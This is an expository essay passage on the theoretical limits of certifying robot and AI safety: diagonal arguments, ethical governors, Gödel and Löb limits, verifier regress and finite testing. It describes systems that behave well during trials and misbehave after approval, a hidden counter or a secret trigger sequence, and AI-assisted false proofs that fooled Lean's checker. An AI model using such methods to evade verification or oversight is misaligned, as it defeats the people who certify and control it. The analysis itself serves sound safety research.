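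Whether the robot receives the verdict matters more. If the verifier reports only to the hospital's manager, and nobody sends the robot a "yes", the robot complies in every run. The correct verdict is then "yes", and the verifier can give it without causing a violation.

The proof also assumes that nobody else can send the same signal. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's condition that at most one verifier connects to the robot during a run does not quite guarantee this, because the one that connects could be a careless verifier that approves everything. The robot would then receive a "yes" and drive into the zone. Because such a run is possible, the robot does not satisfy the zone rule, and a careful verifier can correctly answer "no" without contradiction.

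Making the robot accept only verdicts with a valid digital signature does not prevent this, because a signature is a finite string of bits that someone could guess. The guess is extremely improbable, but even one improbable run counts. The theorem therefore needs a channel that only this verifier could ever use, or at least a guarantee that every other possible sender would give the same verdict. This requirement makes the theorem much less relevant to real robots, which receive signals from sources their certifier does not control.

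### A safe program that the rulebook omits

A program does not need a private channel if it can run the verifier itself. Pérez-Acle uses this idea in a proof about rulebooks. A rulebook approves a program if some finite piece of evidence for it, such as a written proof, passes an automatic check. This evidence is called a certificate. The check always finishes, but the search for a certificate may not. For a rulebook $A$, $V(A,p,c)=1$ means that $c$ is a valid certificate for program $p$.

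Suppose that the rulebook is sound, so it never approves a program that performs the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle constructs a program $q$ that works as follows:

1. It obtains a copy of its own text.
2. It goes through all possible certificates $c=0,1,2,\dots$ and checks whether $V(A,q,c)=1$.
3. If it finds a valid certificate, it performs the forbidden action.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own text. For example, the program can store a template of itself with a gap, then fill the gap with a copy of the template to reconstruct its full text.

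If the rulebook approved $q$, a valid certificate would exist. $q$ would eventually find it and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore never approves $q$. But then the search never succeeds and $q$ never does anything forbidden, so $q$ is a safe program that the rulebook does not approve.

The same idea applies to a delivery robot that does its job faultlessly while searching for its own certificate in the background, a little in every cycle. If it finds one, it drives into the marked zone. A hospital with a sound rulebook will never approve this robot, although it would deliver parcels safely forever.

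The program $q$ consists of the code for checking certificates and a wrapper of fixed length. If the code has $n$ bits, $q$ has $n+O(1)$ bits, where $O(1)$ is a number that does not depend on the rulebook. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple certifiers, one of which approves any program whose text does not contain the forbidden operation. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. No certifier certified its own $q$, and no $q$ performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. The wrapper makes up most of $q$ for certifiers this small, but it would add only about 0.1 per cent to the length of a certifier with a million characters.

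The undecidability of halting already implies that a sound rulebook omits some safe programs. The new proof also shows how to construct such a program. The hospital can add $q$ to its list of approved programs. This is safe because $q$ searches for certificates under the old rules and will still find none. However, the extended rulebook omits another safe program. The hospital can never approve every safe program this way, since every sound rulebook omits infinitely many. If a sound rulebook omitted only finitely many, adding them all would produce a complete rulebook, which is impossible.

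The short argument above proves that $q$ is safe, but the rulebook cannot accept any proof of this. The argument relies on the rulebook being sound, and Gödel's theorems limit what a formal theory can prove about its own soundness.

The result does not show how common omitted programs are. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language. For 98.2 per cent of them, sound methods settled whether the program was safe. These programs are tiny and were not chosen for usefulness, so the figure cannot be applied to deployed agents. Still, it suggests that ordinary programs rarely resemble $q$.

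### Ways out of the contradiction

The checking-module theorem fails if the module may answer "don't know". $A$ then needs an instruction for that answer, but the answer is not false whichever message $A$ sends. A sound certifier can likewise refuse any program it cannot judge, such as $q$. A trained model that labels every program as safe or unsafe does not have this option. Pérez-Acle points out that it must abstain or make a mistake on some program of about its own size.

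A second possibility is to withhold the verdict. If the checking module answers only human observers, $A$ cannot carry out its second step and the proof fails. But a verdict is hard to hide completely in practice. A hospital puts approved robots to work and sends the others back, so a program can treat the presence of real patients as a sign of approval. A robot can therefore behave well throughout its trial and badly afterwards, even if nobody tells it the result. This does not restore the contradiction, because someone could put the robot to work without approval, and a verdict of "no" would then be correct.

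The robot could also work out the verdict itself. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven used the same idea to argue that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Scriven imagined a person, the avoider, who wants above all not to be predicted. The avoider repeats the predictor's calculation to learn the prediction, then does something else.

Lewis and Richardson argue in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, that both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, including the avoider's own calculation, and the avoider has to repeat everything the predictor does. The more one side calculates, the more the other has to, and there may be no point at which both have done enough. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, but if it does not finish, it can only guess.

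Even if every predictor has an avoider that defeats it, there may be no single avoider that defeats them all. The same distinction applies to verifiers. If a robot can run one verifier and do the opposite of what it predicts, a verifier with more resources may still judge the robot correctly.

Pérez-Acle proves a precise version for memory. Consider all programs that use at most $m$ bits of memory, and suppose that a checker is always right about whether they perform a forbidden action. If the checker needed much less memory than this, one of the programs could run the checker on its own text and do the opposite. The checker therefore needs more than $m$ bits, minus an allowance that depends on the length of its code. (A similar argument gives a minimum running time for programs with a time limit.)

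A certifier with a data centre can easily have more memory than a delivery robot. This avoids the impossibility result if the robot does all its own computing, but not if the robot can send queries to the certifier's computers, as $A$ does, because it can then use the certifier's resources.

One could also exclude programs that consult the verifier. A filter can easily reject programs that contain an exact copy of the verifier's code, but a programmer can rewrite that code without changing its answers. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can reliably tell all such rewritten copies from other programs. A more reliable method is to accept only programs that fill in a fixed template, with no instruction for contacting the verifier or running other code. The proofs then do not apply, but this restriction would remove much of the usefulness of a software agent that can download and run a published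 checker.

### The dispute over ethical governors

The verifier can also wait until the system has chosen an action and judge that action instead of predicting it. This possibility settles the dispute over ethical governors, which van Leeuwen and Wiedermann describe as an effective means of verifying that robots' interactions are always ethical. They conclude from their theorem, and repeat in their 2022 report, that observers cannot in general rely on such a governor.

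Roboticists use the term differently. According to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), the governor Ronald Arkin designed blocks, limits or alters an autonomous weapon's use of lethal force when the laws of war or the rules of engagement do not permit it. According to the same paper, such governors evaluate individual actions or short plans.

Suppose the hospital installs such a governor between $A$ and its radio transmitter, and $A$ meets its double at the edge of the zone. $A$ may make any calculation and consult anything, including the governor, but eventually it produces a definite message. The governor blocks the message if it is "go in" and lets it through if it is "stay out". $A$ cannot do the opposite of this verdict because the verdict comes after the message, whereas the diagonal argument requires the verdict to come first.

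Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's own definition of a non-trivial property makes the governor's task easy here. It requires one message that complies and one that does not, whichever robots are involved and whatever state they are in. In the situation used in the proof, the governor therefore needs only a list with two entries and does not have to read $A$'s program.

Their discussion of the theorem supports the same conclusion. To judge an interaction, they write, the module would have to reconstruct the "inner argument" by which the robot chooses its action. If a module could do that, the robot could also use the module and decide against its prediction. This explains well why prediction fails, but it does not apply to a check on the finished message.

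In the same discussion, Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann advise lawmakers that ethical laws for robots must not leave room for meaningful alternative opinions, and they give the rules of chess as an example of good design. They also mention a rule for the trolley problem, in which people die whatever the choice, that always gives preference to the passengers' survival. Clear rules make it easier to judge an action, but they do not make a property trivial in the sense of the theorem as long as a robot can break them. A chess program can attempt an illegal move, and clear rules do not make it easier to predict whether an arbitrary program will do so. The property would be trivial if robots had no way of sending a forbidden message, but then there would be nothing to verify.

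Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's result therefore holds for modules that predict what any robot will do, but they are wrong to extend it to governors that filter actions. Their claim about governors is stronger when a rule concerns an action's consequences, because the governor must then predict them.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a governor of this kind, called a consequence engine. It simulates every available action and scores each outcome by the harm to each person or robot. A collision might count as 4 and a fall into a hole as 10. The engine keeps only the actions least harmful to humans, then narrows these to the ones least harmful to the robot. The robot then chooses whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

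An earlier version had run on small physical robots, with other robots playing humans walking towards a hole. The robot could rescue these "humans" by moving into their path. It succeeded every time when there was one "human", but when there were two, it rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

Dennis and colleagues wanted a proof as well as tests, so they rebuilt the engine for a simulated five-by-five grid with one robot, two humans and a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. Using a model checker, a program that works through every possible execution, they proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove the weaker property that a human did not fall in if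 the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human.

This proof covers a small, finite model. Dennis and colleagues say that they could not reproduce the original experiment in full because the physical world may have infinitely many states, but they did verify the decisions of a particular governor. The property they failed to prove was false because the robot sometimes could not reach the person in time, not because of a diagonal argument.

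Self-reference can return when a governor has to predict another system that consults it. Suppose the hospital's rule forbids any message that leads another robot to enter the zone, and the receiving robot queries the governor and does the opposite of what the governor predicts. The governor cannot predict this robot correctly, but it can still enforce the rule by blocking any message whose effect it cannot determine. That works unless silence could also lead the other robot into the zone, in which case the governor has no option that it knows to be safe.

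### When the verifier is public

Suppose a hospital publishes its rulebook. Manufacturers can then build $q$, which the hospital will refuse although it is harmless. If the rulebook is sound, knowing it will not help them get a dangerous robot approved, because no valid certificate exists for a robot that can break the rule. Publication would help the hospital if outside experts found an error in the rulebook before a manufacturer exploited it.

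Trials do not have this protection. If a manufacturer knows that the trial lasts a week, it can program a robot to comply for eight days. Keeping the length and content of the trial secret makes this harder, but a robot that changes its behaviour after a year would still pass.

A hospital that inspects programs can deal with the robot that waits for approval by requiring it to obey the rule whatever verdict it receives and whoever sends it. The robot that drives into the zone after a "yes" then violates the requirement, and the certifier can correctly refuse it. This removes the contradiction between the verdict and the robot's response, but the requirement is still undecidable, because a robot that ignores all verdicts can run a Turing machine in the background and drive into the zone if the machine halts.

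## Gödel's and Löb's theorems and the limits of safety proofs

A hospital could ask each manufacturer for a mathematical proof that its robot is safe instead of relying on an automatic checker. Some safe robots would still lack one, because every fixed system of proof leaves some true statements about programs unproved. This follows from two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A related theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what a system of proof can establish about its own reliability.

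### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system $F$ consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. An algorithm can check whether a given text is a proof in $F$. We write $F \vdash \varphi$ when the statement $\varphi$ has a proof in $F$. Peano arithmetic (PA), for example, contains the principle of induction and basic rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers. The set theory ZFC is much stronger, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

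By the first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement $G$ open:

$$F \nvdash G \quad\text{and}\quad F \nvdash \neg G$$

Gödel assigned a number to every statement and every proof, so that statements about numbers can also describe proofs. Let $\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ be the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a proof of $\varphi$ in $F$. Gödel constructed a sentence $G$ for which

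$$F \vdash G \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$$

If $F$ proved $G$, one could check that proof by a calculation inside $F$, so $F$ would prove $\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$. But $F$ would also prove $\neg\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$, because this follows from $G$. A consistent $F$ therefore does not prove $G$, which means $G$ is true. To show that $F$ does not prove $\neg G$ either, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence.

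Pérez-Acle's program $q$, which searches for its own certificate and misbehaves if it finds one, is a version of $G$. If the certificates are proofs in $F$, then $q$ is safe exactly when $F$ does not prove that $q$ is safe.

The second theorem concerns the statement that $F$ is consistent, which one can write as $\mathrm{Con}_F = \neg\mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner 0=1\urcorner)$. If $F$ is consistent and includes slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, then

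$$F \nvdash \mathrm{Con}_F$$

Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the proof of the second incompleteness theorem essentially repeats part of the proof of the first inside $F$. This shows that $F \vdash \mathrm{Con}_F \to G$. If $F$ also proved $\mathrm{Con}_F$, it would prove $G$, which the first theorem excludes.

Both theorems are among the most thoroughly checked in mathematics. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives proofs in which a computer has verified every step.

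### Löb's theorem

Anyone who relies on $F$ accepts that if $F$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Löb's theorem shows that $F$ itself can prove this implication only for statements that it proves anyway:

$$\text{if } F \vdash \mathrm{Prov}_F(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \to \varphi, \text{ then } F \vdash \varphi$$

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where $\varphi$ is $0=1$. The implication "if $F$ proves $0=1$, then $0=1$" is equivalent to $\mathrm{Con}_F$, so if $F$ proved $\mathrm{Con}_F$, it would also prove $0=1$.

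Now let $\varphi$ be "this robot never enters the marked zone". A hospital that approves robots on the basis of proofs in $F$ might also want to prove in $F$ that its approvals are reliable, which means proving for each robot that if $F$ proves the robot safe, then the robot is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for robots that $F$ already proves safe. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that a reasoning system cannot in general certify its own proofs without moving to a substantially stronger theory. The same difficulty arises when a system has to trust a rewritten successor, and Löb's theorem also matters for programs that prove facts about each other.

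### A safe robot that cannot be proved safe

Suppose that a manufacturer takes a delivery program that $F$ can prove keeps out of the zone, and adds a background task to it.

1. The robot goes through all possible texts in order, a little in every cycle, and checks whether each one is a proof of $0=1$ in $F$.
2. If it finds such a proof, it drives into the zone.

If $F$ is consistent, no such proof exists and the robot is safe. $F$ is strong enough to follow what the program does, so it proves that the two statements are equivalent:

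$$F \vdash \mathrm{Safe}(r) \leftrightarrow \mathrm{Con}_F$$

where $r$ is the robot. If $F$ proved that $r$ is safe, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem. So $r$ is safe and $F$ cannot prove it.

If $F$ is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including that $r$ is safe, but $r$ will eventually find a contradiction and enter the zone. A proof in $F$ that $r$ is safe would be a good reason to think that $r$ is unsafe.

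The robot's safety is unprovable only relative to $F$. If $F$ is PA, the hospital can use ZFC instead, since ZFC proves that PA is consistent. If $F$ is ZFC, a proof needs an axiom that goes beyond ZFC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that mathematicians today would not regard such a proof as unproblematic and conclusive, although few expect to find a contradiction in ZFC. The hospital could add $\mathrm{Con}_F$ as an axiom and then approve $r$, but it still could not approve a robot that searches the extended system for a contradiction.

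Although $F$ is incomplete, it can prove any violation of a safety property. If a robot can enter the zone, some finite sequence of inputs leads it there, and $F$ can confirm this by calculating the robot's actions step by step. So if $F$ can neither prove nor refute that a robot obeys the zone rule, the robot obeys it. This argument fails for liveness properties, because no finite record shows that a request will stay unanswered forever.

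### How this differs from undecidability

Undecidability means that no algorithm can correctly decide a property for every program in a class, whereas the example of $r$ concerns a single program and rules out proofs only in a single formal system.

The two kinds of result are still closely related. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen showed that the set of robots satisfying a regular, non-trivial property is not confirmable. Proofs in $F$ are finite, checkable evidence. So if the class of robots meets the conditions of their theorem and $F$ proves only true statements, some robot in the class complies but $F$ cannot prove that it does. Gödel's theorem also gives an explicit example.

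These results show that no single fixed, sound proof system can certify every safe program. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any framework adequate for reasoning about a general AI contains Peano arithmetic, so some AI could be safe even though the framework cannot prove it. This is correct, but neither this argument nor the general results show that any AI someone wants to deploy is such a case.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

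Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use a Gödel-style argument to reach a conclusion about AI that sounds much more dramatic. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning, if one defines these terms as follows:

- An AI system receives an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains.
- It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. If the system is randomised, even a tiny chance of a wrong answer makes it inaccurate.
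- A group of people trust it if every member of the group assumes that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if, for every instance where a human has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving that instance.

One of their tasks is to determine whether a program halts on every input. For any AI system $A$ that attempts this, they construct a program called Gödel_program. Its input is a program $P$ and a text $T$ that is supposed to be a record of $A$ examining $P$.

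1. It checks whether $T$ is a genuine record of $A$ examining $P$, and stops if it is not.
2. If the record ends with the verdict that $P$ always halts, it runs $P$ on the input $(P,T)$ and then outputs something different from what $P$ output.
3. If the record ends in any other way, it stops.

Suppose that $A$ is accurate. Then the second step runs only programs that halt, so Gödel_program always halts. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is accurate can give this short proof. But $A$ can never give the verdict that Gödel_program always halts. If it did, someone could run Gödel_program on its own text and the record of that verdict, and Gödel_program would have to output something different from its own output. The opposite verdict would be false, so $A$ has to abstain on a problem that the people who trust it can solve.

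Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that $A$ always finishes and does not enter harmful states itself. They also relax the accuracy requirement to calibration, which lets a system answer "halts" with probability $p$ as long as the program's true chance of halting is within 0.25 of $p$. For any calibrated system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

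The mathematics is sound, but the definitions differ greatly from ordinary usage. People trust doctors and calculators without assuming that they never make a mistake. And if the users trust $A$ only because of a good test record, which the definition allows, they have proved only that Gödel_program halts if $A$ is accurate. $A$ may be able to prove this conditional statement too. The users add the premise that $A$ is accurate, and Löb's theorem explains why $A$ cannot generally supply such a premise about itself.

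The definition of human-level reasoning is even stranger, because people can fail to meet it. Suppose Alice's reasoning could be written as a program, and Bob assumes she never makes a mistake about programs. If Bob is right, the theorem yields a problem that he can solve and Alice cannot, so by this definition Alice does not have human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not want to argue that humans are superior, and they distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorems to argue that minds surpass machines. But their definition still departs from the usual sense of the phrase, in which a system that matched the best mathematicians on everything except its own Gödel_program would reason at a human level.

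The theorem has much the same consequence for certification as Pérez-Acle's $q$. People who know that a verifier is sound can prove the safety of a program that the verifier cannot approve. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a new version of the verifier that handles this program has its own Gödel_program.

### An argument from complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that a fixed verifier must fail even on single, finite interactions if they contain enough information. Hasan encodes an interaction as a string $x = \langle z, y, \Pi\rangle$, where $z$ is the input, $y$ is the system's output and $\Pi$ is a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance. $P(x)$ is the statement that $y$ complies with $\Pi$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A string of a million zeros has low complexity,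 while a string of a million random digits almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Hasan first assumes that compliant interactions are common. For infinitely many lengths $m$, at least $2^{m-d}$ of the $2^m$ strings of length $m$ comply, where $d$ is a constant. There are too few short programs to print them all, so some compliant interactions have a complexity of at least $m-d$. The main theorem is then that for any sound formal theory $T$ and every sufficiently large $n$, $T$ proves no statement of the form

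$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose that $T$ did prove such statements for arbitrarily large $n$. A program could search through all proofs in $T$ until it found one, then print the $x$ in it. This program needs only a description of $T$ and the number $n$, so its length is $c_T + O(\log n)$, where $c_T$ is a constant. But then

$$n < K(x) \le c_T + O(\log n)$$

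which is false for large $n$.

The argument is correct up to this point, but Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above any given complexity. This does not follow. The theorem shows that $T$ cannot prove both that $x$ complies and that $x$ is complex, but a certifier only needs to prove that $x$ complies.

Suppose a robot records its distance from the marked zone a million times, to ten decimal places, and the policy requires every distance to be at least one metre. Sensor noise makes the record almost impossible to compress. $T$ cannot prove that the record has high complexity, but it can easily prove that the robot complied, because this only requires checking that each number is at least 1.

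The same is true whenever an algorithm can compute $P$. For every confirmable set, even a very weak sound theory of arithmetic has a formula that it proves for exactly the members of that set. This is a standard theorem, which Saitou and Noguchi also state and use. If $P$ is computable, the compliant interactions form a confirmable set, so each compliant interaction has a proof of compliance, however complex the interaction is, and Hasan's conclusion is false. In Hasan's own examples, such as stopping distances and collision avoidance, $P$ is normally computable once someone has recorded the interaction.

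If no algorithm computes $P$, some compliant interactions can lack a proof. For example, the output might be a program, and the policy might require that it never do harm. This limitation comes from Gödel's and Turing's arguments, not from high complexity, since even a short program can be impossible to prove safe, and some long programs are easy to prove safe.

Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is a sensible design, but if $T$ really could not certify an interaction, there would be no proof in $T$ to attach.

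### Who verifies the verifier?

The hospital can take reassurance from a proof only if somebody has checked it correctly. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that this leads to an infinite regress. The checker may contain an error, so a second checker has to verify it, and a third has to verify the second. A checker that verifies itself does not help, because an error could cause it to report that it is correct. The chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can raise our confidence but never to 100 per cent, and that AI is therefore unverifiable.

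The premise about confidence is reasonable, but it applies equally to bridges, long division and Yampolskiy's own argument, as Yampolskiy admits. It also concerns what people can be certain of, not whether a proof exists, since a proof that a robot is safe can be correct even if nobody has verified the checker.

Gumbau Mezquita formalises the regress as a tower in which a general AI $M_0$ has a supervisor $M_1$, which has a supervisor $M_2$, and so on. Each supervisor is itself a general AI that modifies its own program, and no algorithm can determine in general whether such a system will keep supervising correctly. Adding another supervisor raises the same problem, so the top supervisor in any finite tower is uncertified. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the supervisors must be this powerful because a weaker one could inspect only part of the behaviour of the system below it.

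That is true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself whether the system is safe. It is not true of one that checks a proof. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but checking it means confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A small, fixed program can do this without understanding the AI or being able to simulate it. The AI could even write the proof itself. The tower then needs only one level, a program that never changes and that people can read in full. (If the AI modifies itself, someone has to supply a new proof.)

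A recent error in Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs, shows how far one can rely on this reply. All Lean proofs pass through a relatively small component called the kernel. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 announced a fix for a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the error to get any theorem accepted, including false ones. The error did not affect comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

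Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed a second error, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that an attacker could exploit even through comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this error but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean had accepted it. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report with a short proof of a contradiction.

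Components outside the kernel also have to be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of an error in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

A small checker therefore ends the regress but does not provide certainty. It replaces an unlimited series of supervisors with the ordinary engineering problem of finding the errors in one small program and whatever it runs on. The problem becomes harder if the system that writes the proofs is good at finding such errors and has something to gain from approval. Using several checkers written by different teams makes a successful attack less likely, but Kumar's example shows that one is still possible.

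### Can arithmetic verify itself after all?

The logician Sergei Artemov disputes the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he accepts that PA does not prove $\mathrm{Con}_{PA}$, but argues that PA can prove its own consistency in a different sense.

Let $C(n)$ be the statement that the number $n$ does not encode a proof of $0=1$ in PA. Gödel's formula $\mathrm{Con}_{PA}$ combines all these statements into one, $\forall x\, C(x)$. Artemov treats consistency as the infinite list $C(0), C(1), C(2), \dots$ instead. A selector proof of such a list has two parts. One is a computable function $s$ that produces a proof of $C(n)$ for each $n$, and the other is a single proof in PA that $s$ always succeeds:

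$$PA \vdash \forall x\,[\,s(x)\text{ is a proof in PA of } C(x)\,]$$

Artemov's function $s$ first computes the complexity of the formulas in the proof with number $n$. PA has no single definition of truth for all arithmetical statements, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. Using the definition for a level that covers the formulas in the proof, $s$ shows that every line is true, so the last line cannot be $0=1$, which is false.

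A much simpler function also satisfies the formula. If $n$ does not encode a proof of $0=1$, the function confirms this by calculation. If $n$ does encode one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including $C(n)$. The same construction works in any formal system with enough arithmetic, even an inconsistent one. Artemov excludes this construction by requiring the selector to come from a genuine informal proof of consistency. He replies that the traditional view also needs an informal judgement about which formula expresses consistency. This is a fair reply to philosophers, but an automatic certifier cannot make that kind of judgement.

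For a robot that searches PA for a contradiction, Artemov's result gives a proof for each $n$ that the robot stays out of the zone for the first $n$ cycles. It also gives a general proof that the method for producing these proofs never fails. To conclude that the robot never enters the zone, the hospital still has to assume that what PA proves about each $n$ is true. Anyone who trusts PA will accept this assumption, but by Löb's theorem PA does not prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true.

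If the hospital accepted selector proofs as certificates, it could approve this robot. Its new rulebook would still be a mechanical procedure, though, so it would omit some other safe programs. For example, Artemov reports that PA has no selector proof for the consistency of the stronger system $PA + \mathrm{Con}_{PA}$, so a robot that searches that system for a contradiction would remain unapproved. Artemov's claim that the result removes a "perceived" logical barrier to self-verifying AI is therefore too strong if it means that one system could certify every safe program. The result does show that a system can establish more about its own proofs than people often think Gödel's theorem allows.

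### Natural safety claims

Robots that search for contradictions are contrived examples, and nobody has measured how often incompleteness affects the claims engineers want to prove. It probably rarely affects them, since ZFC covers ordinary mathematics so well.

PA cannot prove some natural theorems, the best known of which concerns Goodstein sequences. One writes a number in terms of powers of 2, replaces every 2 with a 3, subtracts 1, replaces every 3 with a 4, subtracts 1 again, and so on. The numbers usually become enormous, but they always eventually reach 0. As a contrived example, suppose a robot worked through such a sequence before answering each request, with a starting number taken from the request. It would eventually answer every request, which ZFC can prove but PA cannot.

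Some useful theories avoid incompleteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of real numbers, where an algorithm can settle every statement. Suppose polynomial formulas describe how a robot moves in one cycle and where the zone is. Then "no permitted action carries the robot across the line" is a statement about real numbers, and an algorithm can prove or refute it. This is the main step in an inductive proof of the zone rule. The method does not cover every robot, because a program that counts without limit or stores ever longer lists brings whole numbers back into the problem. Even when the method applies, someone may have to find a stronger condition than the zone rule for the induction to work.

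General-purpose agents could make self-reference more common. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that call the AI system judging them may not be implausible. An agent with internet access could easily run a published proof checker. But it would resemble $q$ or $r$ only if it also misbehaved because the checker found a particular proof, and there is little reason to expect this unless somebody arranges it.

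When engineers cannot find a safety proof, the cause is more likely to be an unsafe system or a difficult proof than incompleteness. A regulator that accepts only proofs in ZFC will therefore reject few useful robots because of incompleteness. Allowing stronger axioms would let the regulator approve some of these, but any new axiom could be false, and a proof that relied on a false axiom would not guarantee that the robot is safe.

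## Finite tests of systems with unbounded interaction

A hospital that cannot get a proof of safety can still test the robot. But if the tester sees only inputs and actions, testing has a limit that is much simpler than those of Turing and Gödel. This limit requires neither self-reference nor unlimited memory, and it applies even to very simple machines.

### Moore's experiments

In 1956 Edward Moore published an analysis of what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His machines are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states. At each step the machine receives an input, which together with the current state determines its output and next state.

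Suppose a robot passes a test of $N$ steps. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that another machine may respond identically to the first $N$ inputs and differently from then on. We can easily build such a machine by adding a step counter to a robot that obeys the zone rule and making the robot ignore the markings once the counter passes $N$. This robot has many more states than the original but needs very little extra memory. A 30-bit counter can count about a billion steps, which takes 34 years at one step per second.

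The tester's skill makes no difference, because both robots produce the same evidence. But the argument gives a different faulty robot for each test, and a longer test would catch that robot, so it does not show that any single faulty robot passes every test.

The fault can also depend on an input that nobody tried. Pérez-Acle describes a program that answers within three steps on every input except one number, on which it runs forever. Finite tests can also reject good programs. To check whether a program leaks a secret, a tester can run it twice with different secrets and compare what it publishes. One of Pérez-Acle's programs publishes the same value in both runs, but much later in one. If the test stops between the two outputs, the tester sees an output from only one run and wrongly concludes that the program leaks.

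Moore also proved that an experiment can destroy the information it is meant to find. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* gives the theorem that there is a machine in which any two states can be distinguished by some experiment, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. This happens, for example, if input $a$ sends states 1 and 3 to the same state with the same output, and input $b$ does the same to states 1 and 2. Every experiment has to begin with $a$ or $b$. If the machine started in state 1, either choice leaves a second possibility that no later input can exclude. An investigator who examines a robot after an accident has the same problem unless somebody saved a copy of its memory.

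### Complete test suites

The counter works only because the tester does not know how many states the robot has. Suppose the hospital's specification is a finite automaton, and the hospital knows that the robot has no more states than the specification. Tsun Chow and M. P. Vasilevskii independently found a method, now known as the W-method, for constructing a finite set of tests for this case. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), any machine within the limit that passes these tests gives the same outputs as the specification on all the infinitely many possible input sequences.

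The tests all start from the same initial state, so the tester must be able to reset the robot. Each test has three parts:

1. A sequence of inputs that leads to a chosen state of the specification.
2. One further input. If the robot may have up to $e$ extra states, the tester tries every sequence of up to $e+1$ further inputs.
3. A sequence that helps to distinguish the specification's states from each other, to check that the robot has ended up in the right one.

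If the robot has no extra states, these tests find all its states and check what it does in each one on every input, so no untested state is left to hold a hidden counter.

With extra states the cost rises steeply. For a specification with $n$ states and $k$ different inputs, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as

$$O(n^2 k^{\,e+1})$$

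Without its constant factor, the formula gives about 650 tests for a specification with 5 states and 26 inputs if the robot has no extra states. One more bit of memory can double the robot's states to 10, which raises the number of tests to about 7.7 billion.

A combination lock, an example that goes back to Moore, shows why no better method can remove this exponential growth. Suppose the robot obeys the zone rule until it receives one particular sequence of 10 letters. It needs only about ten extra states, to keep track of how many letters of the sequence it has received. For a tester who does not know the sequence, there are

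$$26^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{14}$$

possibilities, and nothing in the robot's behaviour shows that a guess was nearly right. Even in a single stream of letters arranged so that the sequences overlap and each occurs once, trying them all at a thousand letters per second would take about 4,500 years.

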